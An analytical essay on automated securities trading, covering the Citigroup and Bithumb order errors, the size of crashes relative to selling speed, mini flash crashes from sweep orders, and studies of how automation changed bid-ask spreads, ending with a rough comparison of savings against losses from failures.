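Citigroup's system used "hard" blocks, which a trader could not override, and "soft" ones, which produced only a warning. The system now listed 711 warnings in a window that showed 18 at a time. Most were soft warnings that individual orders were worth more than $50 million or exceeded 30 percent of a stock's average daily volume. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom and gave no figure because of the missing data. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. A final window showed the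 value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

From there an execution algorithm took over and sliced each order in line with expected volume, just as Citigroup had designed it to.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on single orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
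| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still running when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The values do not add up exactly because the regulators rounded them. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes before the trader cancelled everything. That is about $100 million a minute, two-thirds of Knight's rate. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

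*The Citi fat finger fines and UI design*, by the law firm Linklaters, credits automated systems with blocking 95 percent of the basket and blames the manual controls for the rest. This is roughly right, but it overstates how well the automated systems worked, because $163 billion of the blocked orders had already begun to trade. Automated controls stopped about 57 percent of the basket before any shares were sold, and at least one large part of that was luck. The hard block on single orders was set at $2 billion, which caught only the largest stocks in a basket 7,600 times too big. If the basket had been only 100 times too big, it would have been worth $5.8 billion, and few if any of its orders would have reached that limit.

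The slow pace of Citigroup's algorithm helped more. It was set to trade over the rest of the day, so when the trader stopped it, it had sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion it received. The algorithm made no error of its own, and its schedule left time for a person to intervene, whereas Knight's router sent orders as fast as it could.

Citigroup's European desk had no hard block on the value of a whole basket, although the equivalent desk in New York had had one, set at $4 billion, since May 2013. The firm extended the block to Europe within two weeks of the error. It also cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. Staff had raised that percentage from 5 to 15 in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and nobody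 had reviewed it since.

The monitoring failed much as Knight's had. The team responsible was on leave and had handed monitoring over to another desk eight minutes before the order. That desk received 284 alerts about large orders but did not act on them. Its staff telephoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team's system filtered out most of the alerts, and the team sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had found the mistake alone, after noticing a position of the wrong sign and size on a risk screen, and needed several attempts to cancel the order. British rules by then required firms to have "kill functionality", a way to cancel all their untraded orders immediately.

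Citigroup had been warned more often than Knight. In August 2020 its own auditors reported that nobody was monitoring traders' overrides of soft blocks in its European trading systems, so mistaken orders might disrupt the market. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised the firm's controls repeatedly between 2018 and 2022.

One of the earlier incidents the authority describes resembles Knight's more closely than the basket does. In January 2021 staff asked for a check in Citigroup's router to be removed because another system already performed it. A software bug caused the removal to switch off the control against duplicate orders as well, along with checks on volume and price. In May the router began sending orders in one stock at about 600 a second. An exchange noticed the problem, and Citigroup's staff had stopped it by 14:45, after 1,066,493 orders, or about half an hour at that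 rate. The firm's monitoring missed the problem because the alerts came from the control that the bug had disabled.

The fines totalled about £62 million, more than the trading loss. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the Prudential Regulation Authority, describes the authority's case as its first under its algorithmic trading rules.

### Mistaken units in 2026

The closest recent parallel in the size of the error comes from the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb. On 6 February 2026 it meant to share 620,000 won, about $400, among 249 winners of a promotion. Financial News (2026) reports that someone entered the amount in the wrong unit and the exchange credited users with 620,000 bitcoins, worth roughly 60 trillion won, or nearly 100 million times the intended sum.

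The credits existed only as entries in Bithumb's own records, but some users sold them, and the price on the exchange fell sharply. Critics cited in The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades* blamed the lack of a second approval. Korean regulators called for inspections to find out whether exchanges verify payments more than once and check them against their ledgers, according to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts* (2026). Bithumb paid users about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation, according to Lee's *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (2026).

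No trading algorithm made this mistake, so it is weak evidence about the risks of trading quickly. It resembles the Citigroup case in that a person confused units with value, and no control compared the total with what the exchange could plausibly have meant to pay or with the number of bitcoins it held.

Some brokers now let small investors connect AI agents to their accounts. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* compares the safeguards. Coinbase lets customers cap the money an agent can use and the size of each trade, and Robinhood confines the agent to a separately funded account that the customer can disconnect. Such an account limits the total loss however fast the agent trades, provided the agent cannot borrow, whereas Knight's $2 million account limit did not cap its total loss. On these platforms, customers bear the losses from an agent's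 bad trades.

### Firms that never appear in an enforcement order

Regulators wrote the Knight order to show that the firm had broken a rule, so it describes the missing controls in detail. It does not cover what the controls would have cost, whether anyone at Knight had asked for them, or who profited from the other side of the trades. A second technician could plausibly have prevented the failure, but no one tested this, and a hurried colleague might have missed the same mistake.

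The larger gap in the record is that it does not cover other firms. If 100 brokers had old code on their servers and no stop on their routers in 2012, and one of them failed that year, a broker with these weaknesses had about a one percent chance of disaster. If only five brokers had these weaknesses, the chance was 20 percent. The Knight order is equally consistent with both cases. It also does not show how many faulty routers other firms' controls stopped after a second or two, since firms have little reason to publicise such events and regulators have little reason to penalise them.

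We know from Citigroup's notices that its hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders, but the notices exist only because other orders got through. They also record that in August 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority wrote to the firms it regulated about problems it had found across the market in their trading controls, and about how little progress the industry had made in fixing them. It stressed automated controls and blocks on large trades. Weak controls were therefore probably much more common than losses on the scale of Knight's, though nobody has published the figures needed to say by how much.

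## Comparisons across crashes: whether speed made the falls worse

We can't rerun 6 May 2010 with a floor broker handling the fund's order, so the closest substitute is to compare crashes in which the selling took minutes with crashes in which it took days. But the sales also differed enormously in size, so the comparison needs an estimate of how far prices would have fallen if each sale had been made at an ordinary pace.

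Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, made such estimates for five episodes between 1929 and 2010. Kyle had already worked on two of them, first for the presidential task force on the 1987 crash and later as a co-author of the study of E-mini accounts on the day of the Flash Crash.

### From the size of a sale to the size of a fall

After 1987 many economists thought that portfolio insurers had sold too little to cause the crash. Hayne Leland, who co-invented portfolio insurance, and the economist Mark Rubinstein calculated that the insurers' sales on 19 October came to 0.2 percent of the value of American shares. They doubted that sales this small could lower prices by 20 percent. Studies of single companies seemed to support them, since selling 1 percent of a company's shares usually lowered the price by 1 percent at most.

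Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that such findings do not carry over directly to the whole market, because trading there runs at a different speed. They estimate that a new decision to buy or sell a large amount, which they call a bet, arrives about every four minutes in a stock near the bottom of the S&P 500 and about once a second in the American market as a whole. One day in the whole market therefore corresponds to about 225 days in the smaller stock, and selling 5 percent of the market's daily volume is like selling 5 percent of that stock's volume every day for 225 days.

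Their formula is:

fall = 0.05% × *S* × (volume ÷ $40 million)^(1/3) × (volatility ÷ 2%)^(4/3)

*S* is the sale as a percentage of a normal day's volume. Volume is the value traded on a normal day, in 2005 dollars, and volatility is the typical size of a daily price change. For very large sales they compound the result, so the predicted fall cannot exceed 100 percent. They estimated the 0.05 percent from more than 400,000 orders that institutions placed between 2001 and 2005 when moving money from one fund manager to another. They could use these orders because such orders usually have little to do with news about the company.

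The formula works for purchases too. The pension fund's 500,000 shares were 5 percent of a normal day's volume of $200 million. If the stock typically moves 2 percent a day, the fund would push the price up by about 0.43 percent, or 9 cents. It would pay about half that increase on the average share, roughly $21,000 in all. For a sale of 5 percent of a day's volume in the whole American market, assuming volume of $270 billion a day and volatility of 1 percent, the formula predicts a fall of about 1.9 percent.

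### Five sales

| Episode | Seller | Time taken | Share of a normal day's volume | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 1929 | Investors who had borrowed to buy shares | A week | 265% | 46% | 25% |
| Mid-October 1987 | Portfolio insurers | Four days | 67% | 17% | 32% |
| 22 October 1987 | One customer, in futures | Minutes | 2.3% | 6.3% | 22% |
| January 2008 | Société Générale, a French bank | Three days | 28% | 11% | 9.4% |
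| 6 May 2010 | A mutual fund company, in futures | 20 minutes | 1.5% | 0.6% | 5.1% |

By the older reasoning, none of these sales should have lowered prices by even 1.5 percent.

Société Générale was selling €50 billion of futures on European share indexes that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had secretly bought. The bank discovered the positions over a weekend, and the French regulator let it delay the announcement for three days so that it could sell quietly. It lost €6.4 billion on them. In a 2019 draft, Kyle and Obizhaeva put the cost of the selling itself at about €2.8 billion. Adding what the positions had lost before the selling began, they estimated a total loss of €5.1 billion or €7.4 billion, depending on when Kerviel had bought. The reported loss falls between these totals. This comparison is a useful check on the formula because it doesn't rely on the size of the market's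 fall.

Kyle and Obizhaeva think speed explains much of the difference between predicted and actual falls. In the two episodes that lasted minutes, prices fell about three and a half times as far as predicted in one and about eight times as far in the other, then recovered. In 1929, prices fell only about half as far as predicted. New York banks took over many of the loans that other lenders were calling in, which spread the forced selling over several weeks.

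Kyle and Obizhaeva offer a reason why fast selling should do more damage. Buyers who see someone selling very quickly suspect that he knows something bad, and they lower their prices before finding out. When no bad news arrives, prices recover, even if he is still selling. In a model they developed with a third economist, selling 15 times faster than normal has 15 times the temporary effect on price. The fund sold about 15 times faster in 2010 than in its earlier sale, but the fall was only about eight times the prediction.

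### Problems with the comparison

The predictions depend on what counts as normal volume and volatility. The table uses the month before each crash. Using the year before instead lowers the prediction for 1929 from 46 to 27 percent, close to the actual 25, and removes most of the evidence that slow selling did less harm. The gap between predicted and actual falls is more robust in the fast cases. For 22 October 1987, the same change lowers the prediction to 1.7 percent, even further below the actual fall of 22 percent.

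Kyle and Obizhaeva also treated the two fast sales differently. For 22 October 1987, they counted only the futures market and used the volatility of a month that included the crash. For 2010, they counted both stocks and futures and used the volatility of a calm month. When they counted only futures for 2010 and assumed a volatility of 2 percent, because the morning had already been turbulent, the predicted fall rose to between 2.4 and 2.9 percent. The actual fall was then about twice the prediction instead of eight times.

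The selling of 1929 was also probably not slow. The estimated forced sales in the last week of October came to about half of a normal week's trading. Portfolio insurers sold about 17 percent of normal volume over their four days, and Société Générale about 9 percent over three. The fund in 2010 sold about 29 percent of what the stock and futures markets together would normally trade in 20 minutes. Relative to normal volume, the sellers of 1929 were faster than all of these, and only the seller of 22 October 1987 was faster.

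Nobody recorded the forced sales of 1929. Kyle and Obizhaeva inferred them from a fall of $2.44 billion in loans to brokers, less a rise of $1.26 billion in bank loans secured on shares. They had only monthly figures for part of the lending and assumed that all of October's change happened in the last week. If some of it came earlier, investors sold less in that week and their prediction is too high.

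The good match in 2008 may be partly luck. The European index reached its low on Monday 21 January, the first of the bank's three days of selling, but the formula attributes the fall to the sale of the whole €50 billion. Share prices were also falling around the world that day, and on Tuesday the Federal Reserve cut interest rates by three-quarters of a percentage point, which raised prices while the bank was still selling.

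In a 2013 draft, Kyle and Obizhaeva called it puzzling that the bank's unannounced sale did less harm, relative to the prediction, than the portfolio insurers' sales, which many people expected. Gennotte and Leland's model of the 1987 crash implies that an unannounced sale should do more harm, because buyers in it are most alarmed by selling they cannot identify. Expecting a sale may help only if buyers are ready to take the other side, and in October 1987 other traders instead sold ahead of the insurers.

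The choice of formula matters more than any of this. Many traders use one in which the price change grows with the square root of the amount sold, so selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far. Kyle and Obizhaeva's 2019 draft reports that the square-root formula fits ordinary orders somewhat better than theirs, but theirs does slightly better for the largest 1 percent of orders in the busiest stocks. By the usual square-root formula, the portfolio insurers' sales would have lowered prices by about 1.1 percent. The actual fall was 29 times that. In the two fast episodes, the falls were 17 and 39 times the predictions, so the fast episodes no longer stand out. By this formula, the amount sold explains little of any crash, fast or slow, and news or fear must explain the rest.

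The five cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Kyle and Obizhaeva could include a sale only if a crash followed and someone published the amount, so large sales that caused no crash are missing. From the sizes of ordinary orders, Kyle and Obizhaeva estimate that sales as large as the two fast ones should happen several times a year, and they suspect that most cause no crash because the sellers take longer. If so, records of those sales would be a much better test of speed than the crashes are. The estimate is rough, however. The same calculation implies that sales as large as the other three should happen once in hundreds or thousands of years, but all three happened within 80 years.

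### Fast falls with people in charge

A floor broker carried out the sale of 22 October 1987 by hand. Two minutes before the New York Stock Exchange opened, a customer whom the press identified as the investor George Soros ordered the sale of 1,200 S&P futures contracts at any price down to 200, compared with the previous close of 258. The price dropped to 200 within minutes, and the broker filled the order there. At 8:34, Chicago time, he filled a second, identical order. The customer lost about $60 million, and over the next two hours the futures regained the previous day's level.

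The broker also oversold the second order by 651 contracts, more than half its size, and his firm had to bear the loss. Soros's fund sued the brokerage, alleging that traders had conspired to hold the price down while they filled his orders. On a trading floor, potential buyers can see who is selling and guess how much more is coming.

This sale and the one in 2010 shared two features that do not depend on a computer. Both sellers had almost given up control of the price. The 1987 seller set a limit more than 20 percent below the last close, and the 2010 seller chose a program that ignored price. Arbitrage between futures and shares also worked badly both times. On 22 October the stock exchange had not yet opened, and in 2010 traders may have lost confidence in the quotes for shares. The 1987 sale was only a fourteenth as large as the one in 2010, though it came three days after the worst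 crash on record, when few people would have been eager to buy. It is good evidence that a person can cause a sudden crash, but we can infer little from it about whether a program would have done better or worse that morning.

Share prices also fell and recovered suddenly in 1962, before any exchange had automated trading. The SEC's *The Market Break of May 1962* (1963), a chapter of a special study for Congress, describes a week of steep declines followed by a 5.7 percent fall in the Dow on Monday 28 May. That is slightly more than the E-mini fell in the worst 13 minutes of the Flash Crash. The Dow regained Monday's 35-point loss by rising 27 points on Tuesday and nine on Thursday, after a holiday.

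Much of the confusion arose because people could not process information fast enough. The ticker tape, which printed each trade for brokers around the country, fell so far behind on Monday that the last trade appeared at 5:58 p.m., almost two and a half hours after the close. At 1:00 p.m. on Tuesday the published Dow was down 13.61 points. The SEC's staff found from the trades made by then that it had actually been up 7.72, so anyone who sold because the tape showed falling prices was selling during a recovery.

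Orders also reached the floor late. Some customers sold at prices far from those they had seen when they placed the order, and others' cancellations arrived after the trade. There were so many odd-lot orders that clerks sorted some of them in the smoking rooms. Members lost track of their own trades, and the exchange revised its figures for the week three times over the next nine months. In the over-the-counter market, the late tape and falling prices led some dealers to stop quoting, as many firms' programs did in 2010. Time's *Wall Street* (1963) quoted a specialist who explained his colleagues' behavior to the SEC by saying that they "get frightened."

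The SEC's account shows that in 1962 dealers withdrew, and prices fell and rebounded, without automated trading. Slow trading gave buyers more time. On Tuesday morning several large brokerage firms wired their branches that some good-quality stocks were now cheap, and customers could act on the advice that day. The 2010 episode lasted about half an hour, too short for most investors to hear about it. But the delays in 1962 also prolonged the harm, because investors kept trading on outdated prices for hours.

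A later case comes from the bond market, where machines did much of the trading. On 15 October 2014 the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and returned to its starting level in the 12 minutes between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. The bonds' price rose by roughly 1.4 percent and fell back. A joint report in 2015 by the staffs of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC, the CFTC and the New York Fed found no single cause. Kyle and Obizhaeva, who misdated the episode to 2016, left it out because nobody had published the size of the trades that began it. Their formula starts from the size of an order, so it cannot explain this swing if no large order began it.

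### Crashes lasting less than two seconds

Much smaller crashes happen far more often, so studying them avoids the problem of having only five cases. The data company Nanex counted a mini flash crash whenever a stock's price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, up or down, by more than 0.8 percent in total, within 1.5 seconds. Neil Johnson and his co-authors analysed 18,520 of these from 2006 to 2011, about a dozen per trading day.

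Johnson's group concluded that, at these speeds, the market had moved from people and machines trading together to machines trading alone. They thought the crashes arose from many programs reacting to one another and were "not simply the product of some pathological regulatory rule". The ten companies most prone to the tiny crashes were large international banks, which the group took as a hint that the crashes were connected to the financial crisis. But the banks' share prices were already falling steeply in 2008, so anything that made traders nervous about banks could have produced the same list.

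In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) propose a rival explanation based on the trade-through rule, which protects only the best price on each exchange. A seller can use an "intermarket sweep order", which tells an exchange to trade immediately without checking for better prices elsewhere. The seller must simultaneously send orders to take every protected quote on the other exchanges.

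Suppose two exchanges each have a bid for 200 shares at $20.00. Exchange A also has bids for 200 shares at $19.90 and 200 at $19.60, and Exchange B has one for 5,000 at $19.99. A trader who wants to sell 800 shares sends 200 to B, which satisfies the rule, and sweeps A with the other 600. The price on A falls 2 percent, to $19.60, while the 5,000-share bid on B goes untouched. The trader receives $96 less than if he had sent the last 400 shares to B, but he sells all 800 at once.

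Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 mini flash crashes from four volatile months, September to November 2008 and May 2010. The average crash moved the price by 2.45 percent in 0.41 seconds. They traced 68 percent to sweep orders and 5 percent to ordinary orders that an exchange had partly sent elsewhere before filling the rest itself. They could not classify the remaining 28 percent. In one example, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 percent in less than 0.4 seconds on 7 October 2008 and immediately recovered. The fall consisted of 58 trades, 57 of them marked as sweeps, for 86,000 shares worth about $10 million, the same amount as the pension fund's purchase.

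The markings are strong evidence of how most of these crashes happened. Sweeps made up 87 percent of the trades in them, compared with 32 percent of volume on the day of the Flash Crash, an unusually frantic day. The markings are weaker evidence that regulation was the cause. Without the rule, the trader in the example could have sold all 800 shares on A and pushed the price down further. Golub and colleagues studied only months when the rule was in force, so they had no period without it for comparison. Their finding is also compatible with part of what Johnson's group believed, since a program has to decide to send the sweep and other programs may react to it.

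Golub and colleagues suspected high-frequency traders because only brokers and traders with special access can send sweep orders. But brokers also send orders for pension funds and mutual funds, and an algorithm executing one of those orders quickly could sweep an exchange just as a high-frequency firm could. Public trade records don't show whose order it was.

A floor broker would hardly have caused a fall like Goldman's, because he would have sold the shares bit by bit and stopped to look for buyers. A person also could not have intervened in less than half a second. Most of the cost probably fell on the seller, who accepted the low prices, but trading also became more expensive for others. In the minute after a crash, the gap between the best bid and the best offer on any exchange averaged 0.58 percent of the price, compared with 0.24 percent in the minute before. For a $20 stock, that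 is a rise from about 5 cents to 12, so an investor trading 100 shares in that minute would pay about $3.40 more.

The average mini flash crash moved a price by only 2.45 percent, too little to reach the exchanges' 5 percent price bands. Golub and colleagues wanted regulators to consider banning sweep orders. They also discussed protecting every quote on every exchange, but thought this would be very costly and hard to enforce, since traders often cancel quotes before an order can reach them. The SEC's 2026 proposal would instead reduce protection by abolishing the trade-through rule. By Golub and colleagues' account, this would not stop the crashes, because a seller in a hurry could then ignore the best prices on other exchanges as well as the next-best ones, subject only to a broker's duty of best execution.

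## Natural experiments: what automation did to everyday trading costs

Crashes take up a few hours in a decade, and the case for automation rests mainly on all the other days, when investors buy and sell at prices that programs help to set. A saving of a fraction of a cent per share adds up over billions of shares. According to the review *What do we know about high frequency trading*, the main benefit is that if machines can act as intermediaries at lower cost, competition can pass the saving on to investors as narrower spreads and smaller commissions. The review also warns that fast traders may exploit slow ones and that firms may waste money racing one another.

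### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

Computers sent the New York Stock Exchange about 35 messages a minute (orders, cancellations and trade reports) for an average large stock in early 2001, and about 250 by the end of 2005. Spreads narrowed over the same years. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2007), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, warn against concluding that one trend caused the other. Spreads also depend on volatility, and they jumped when share prices fell sharply in 2001 and 2002. Algorithmic trading might even widen spreads if traders used it mainly to snipe outdated quotes.

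Over the five years of data, a given stock had narrower spreads in months when it had more algorithmic trading. But once the researchers removed the changes that affected all stocks in the same month, more algorithmic trading went with wider spreads. That doesn't prove that programs widened spreads, because they may be drawn to stocks where wider spreads let them earn more.

A rule change that reaches some stocks before others gives a better test. Suppose one stock switches to a new system in February and its spread falls from 5 basis points (hundredths of a percent) to 4.2. Over the same weeks, the spread of a similar stock that switches in May falls from 5 to 4.7. The calmer market explains 0.3 basis points of the first stock's fall, and the new system explains the other 0.5. This works only if the two spreads would otherwise have moved together and nobody chose the early stocks because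 their spreads were about to narrow.

### Automatic quoting in 2003

Until 2003, clerks at the specialists' posts typed in most quote changes at the New York Stock Exchange, and they could barely keep up. The exchange wanted to free them to handle a new kind of quote for large orders, so it began using software to publish the best bid and offer whenever its electronic order book changed. Hardly anyone used the large quotes, and the exchange dropped them in 2005 but kept automatic quoting. It had automated quoting to add capacity, as the usual account of automation would predict.

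Six large stocks made the switch on 29 January 2003, more than 200 others followed over two months, and the rest switched on 27 May. Hendershott and colleagues compared stocks that had switched with stocks still waiting, using data on 1,082 companies from December 2002 to July 2003. Message traffic in the most active fifth of stocks rose by about half. After the switch, a trader's program could immediately detect that a spread had widened and post a better price.

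In the largest fifth of stocks, the quoted half-spread narrowed by about 0.5 basis points, or roughly a tenth. The effective half-spread, which is the gap between the price investors paid and the midpoint of the bid and offer, narrowed by 0.17 basis points. That saves the pension fund $170 on its $10 million purchase and the investor with 100 shares about three cents.

Most of the gain came from an unexpected place. The effective half-spread has two parts:

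effective half-spread = price impact + market maker's revenue

Suppose an investor buys a share at $20.01 when the midpoint is $20.00, and five minutes later the midpoint is $20.006. The investor paid one cent above the midpoint. The market maker keeps 0.4 cents of it as revenue, because the share he sold is now worth 0.6 cents more. That 0.6 cents is the price impact. Hendershott and his co-authors found that automation raised market makers' revenue in large and medium-sized stocks, although they had expected programs to compete it away, and that price impact fell by more than revenue rose. Their explanation is that programs cancelled outdated quotes before better-informed traders could reach them, and that few firms yet had programs good enough to compete for the extra revenue.

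The published abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011), calls the paper the first analysis of the question. By that account, nobody had tested whether these programs made trading cheaper until several years after they became common.

The experiment has limits. The exchange started with heavily traded stocks whose specialists liked new technology. In smaller companies the researchers found no reliable effect, perhaps because most of them switched together on the last day, which left no later stocks to compare them with. The estimates also can't be extrapolated far. Applied to a typical swing in algorithmic trading over the five years, they imply that the quoted half-spread would fall by 5.8 basis points, more than its average of 5.3. The exchange had automated the typing of quotes, which helped other people's programs, but specialists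 still set prices and executed most trades by hand.

### The Hybrid Market, 2006 to 2007

The Hybrid Market, which the exchange introduced partly to keep its quotes protected under the trade-through rule, went much further in replacing people. Hendershott and Moulton (2007), in *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*, studied 500 New York stocks that switched between October 2006 and January 2007. Because nearly half switched in early December, stocks that had not yet switched made a poor comparison, so Hendershott and Moulton matched each stock with a NASDAQ stock of similar price and company size.

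Trading became much faster. The average time to fill an order that could trade at once fell from about seven seconds to two in the largest stocks, and from 37 seconds to 16 in the smallest. The published version, Hendershott and Moulton's *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (2011), reports a fall from ten seconds to less than one for market orders.

Trading also became more expensive. Relative to the NASDAQ stocks, effective spreads widened by 0.53 basis points, or nearly 10%, for all but the smallest companies. For the largest fifth of companies, they widened by 0.43 basis points from 2.78. These figures are full spreads, and a buyer pays half, so the pension fund's purchase would cost about $215 more. That is slightly more than automatic quoting had saved it, although the two studies used different samples.

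Over a full year around the change, New York's spreads fell, but NASDAQ's fell by about 0.67 basis points more. A before-and-after comparison of New York alone would have made the Hybrid Market look like an improvement.

Their proposed explanation is that the floor had rewarded fair dealing. A broker who used private information against a specialist had to face him again the next day and could expect worse treatment. Trades between people on the floor moved prices less than purely electronic trades before the change, and more afterwards. Floor traders' share of volume fell from 15 to 11 percent in the two months around each stock's switch.

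The two versions differ on price quality. The 2007 draft reports larger short-term price swings and no change in how efficiently prices reflected information. The 2011 abstract reports less noise and more efficient prices. Both report wider spreads, so that finding is safer.

### Who gets the extra speed

Foucault and Moinas (2018), in *Is Trading Fast Dangerous?*, a review of theory and evidence, explain why such results can conflict. Faster trading increases the losses of traders whose quotes others snipe, but it also increases competition among market makers and lets buyers and sellers find each other sooner, and either the harm or the benefits can be larger.

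European evidence suggests that fast traders can lower trading costs when they act as market makers. Chi-X, a low-fee electronic exchange, began trading Dutch shares in April 2007. Menkveld's *High Frequency Trading and the New-Market Makers* identifies one large high-frequency firm whose arrival coincided with Chi-X's growth and a 50 percent fall in the spread. In 80 percent of its trades, the firm posted the price and someone else accepted it. It made about 1,400 trades a day in each stock across Chi-X and the older exchange Euronext, with a gross profit of about €0.88 per trade.

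Chi-X charged nothing for changing orders and paid traders whose posted orders were filled, so some of that 50 percent may be due to lower fees and competition between exchanges. Menkveld and Jovanovic (2011), in *Middlemen in Limit-Order Markets*, used Belgian shares, which Chi-X did not yet trade, to control for changes in the wider market. They estimate that the fast firm's entry reduced losses on quotes to better-informed traders by 23 percent and increased trading by 17 percent. In their model, this realised only one percentage point more of the possible gains from trade, about a tenth of the improvement a well-designed auction would have produced.

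Stockholm's exchange provided a cleaner test of speed alone when it offered faster connections to firms that kept their computers in its data centre. Jonathan Brogaard and three co-authors found that the buyers were mainly market makers, who used the speed to avoid outdated quotes, and that trading became cheaper even for firms without the upgrade. Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov found the opposite with microwave links, which rain interrupts. When storms took away the fastest firms' advantage, trading costs fell. Stockholm's upgrade went mostly to firms that were posting quotes, while microwave links also serve firms that trade against outdated quotes before they can be updated.

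In April 2012 Canada's regulator tried to reduce message traffic by charging firms partly by the number of messages they sent. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that programs then sent about 30 percent fewer messages and that the spread rose by about 9 percent. That adds nine cents to the cost of buying 100 shares at a two-cent spread. The fee covered all Canadian shares at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with, but the direction of the change agrees with the New York result of 2003.

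The newest study, published in 2026, found that Taiwan's switch from auctions to continuous trading mostly benefited small and medium-sized companies, the reverse of the pattern in New York in 2003. Aldridge reports that these companies' shares also earned unusually high returns around the switch, a sign that investors valued easier trading. An earlier study of Taiwan, by Twu and Wang, found that shortening the interval between auctions improved the market overall but had mixed effects on the accuracy of prices.

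### Small investors and large orders

The spread is a good measure of cost for somebody buying 100 shares. Automatic quoting plainly helped this investor, since the shares on offer at the best price still far exceeded the order. The Hybrid Market probably hurt the same investor, because it cost about four cents more and saved only around nine seconds. In that time, a $20 stock that moves 2 percent a day typically moves less than a cent, and it is as likely to fall as to rise. Hendershott and Moulton accept that small investors who don't care about speed were worse off.

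The spread is a poor measure of trading costs for large orders. After automatic quoting, the value of shares available at the best price, which averaged about $92,000, fell by roughly 4 percent for each 10 percent fall in the spread. Someone trading that amount would still save money, paying less on 96 percent of the order and a little more on the rest. But the pension fund's order is more than 100 times as large. Under Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula, pushing up the price costs the fund about $21,000, so if automation changed that cost by even 1 percent, the effect would exceed the $170 saved on the spread.

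The New York studies measure the cost of each trade, not the total cost of a large order split into many trades. Programs made those pieces smaller, and the average trade fell from 376 shares to 290 when the Hybrid Market arrived. An institution could therefore face narrower spreads and still pay more in total if others detected its trading pattern, or it could pay less because it no longer needed a floor broker. Hendershott and Moulton thought that institutions that work large orders or trade several stocks together might gain more from the extra speed than they lost to the wider spread.

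Automation may also lower trading costs for one group while raising them for another. In Gerig and Michayluk's basic model, a program that compares orders across stocks leaves the average spread unchanged, but investors who trade for ordinary reasons pay less and those with superior information pay more. A fund manager who does careful research belongs to the second group, and so might object to a change that benefits most savers.

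### A year's savings against three failures

Advocates of automation can make a strong argument from these results. The savings reach almost everyone who trades, every day, while disasters are years apart. Prices recovered from the Flash Crash within about half an hour, and Knight's owners bore most of its loss. People were setting the prices in New York during the 1987 crash, and share prices also crashed in 1962 without any trading programs, so a return to human trading would give up the savings and would not end the crashes.

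We can test this with rough arithmetic. The SEC's figure for trading in January 2026 is $20 trillion, or $240 trillion a year at that rate. We assume that investors pay half the spread to a market maker on half of that volume, and that the effects measured in 2003 to 2008 still hold. For Chi-X, we also assume that spreads would be twice as wide without automation and that they are now 2.78 basis points, the 2006 figure for New York's largest stocks.

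This estimate of the losses assumes that sellers on 19 October 1987 received 10 percent less than they would have without the formulas. About $41 billion of stocks and futures traded that day, so sellers would have lost $4.1 billion, or about $12 billion in today's money. For 2010, the estimate assumes a loss of $1 billion, well above the roughly $120 million that the fund itself would have lost by selling 3 percent too low on average. Knight lost $460 million. Over 39 years, the three losses total about $14 billion in today's money.

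| Item | Assumption | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| Saving, at the 2003 rate | Half-spread narrower by 0.17 basis points | $2.0 billion |
| Saving, at the Chi-X rate | Half-spread narrower by 1.4 basis points | $17 billion |
| Extra cost, at the Hybrid rate | Half-spread wider by 0.22 basis points | $2.6 billion |
| Three failures, at their original size | $14 billion over 39 years | $0.4 billion |
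| Three failures, with 1987 scaled to today's trading | $102 billion over 39 years | $2.6 billion |

At their original size, the failures cost about a fifth of even the smaller saving, but they happened in a much smaller market than the one used to calculate the savings. About $1 trillion of shares now changes hands on an ordinary day, so a 10 percent loss to one day's sellers would be $100 billion. Scaled this way, the failures cancel the smaller saving and equal about 15 percent of the larger one.

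Automation's benefits still exceed its costs if its total effect on spreads resembles what happened at Chi-X, and roughly equal them if it resembles the effect of the 2003 change. If the Hybrid estimate is closer, automation made trading more expensive, even before counting any crash. I suspect the true saving is nearer the upper figure, because the New York studies each measured one late step, after programs had already replaced much expensive labour. No natural experiment has compared a whole market run by people with the same market run by machines.

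### Costs that the sum leaves out

Losses from temporary price falls are hard to include in the total. When an investor sells a $40 share for a cent, the buyer gains what the seller loses, so there is no net loss across all traders. The table includes only the sellers' losses, which overstates the waste. But it leaves out the costs when investors lose confidence and stop trading, or when a company postpones selling new shares after a crash. Nobody has a good figure for either.

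The sum also combines gains and losses that fall on different people. An investor who saves three cents on each purchase would need about 40,000 purchases to make up for the $1,190 lost on 100 shares sold at $8.10 during the Flash Crash. Most investors never suffer such a loss, and their savings don't compensate the few who do.

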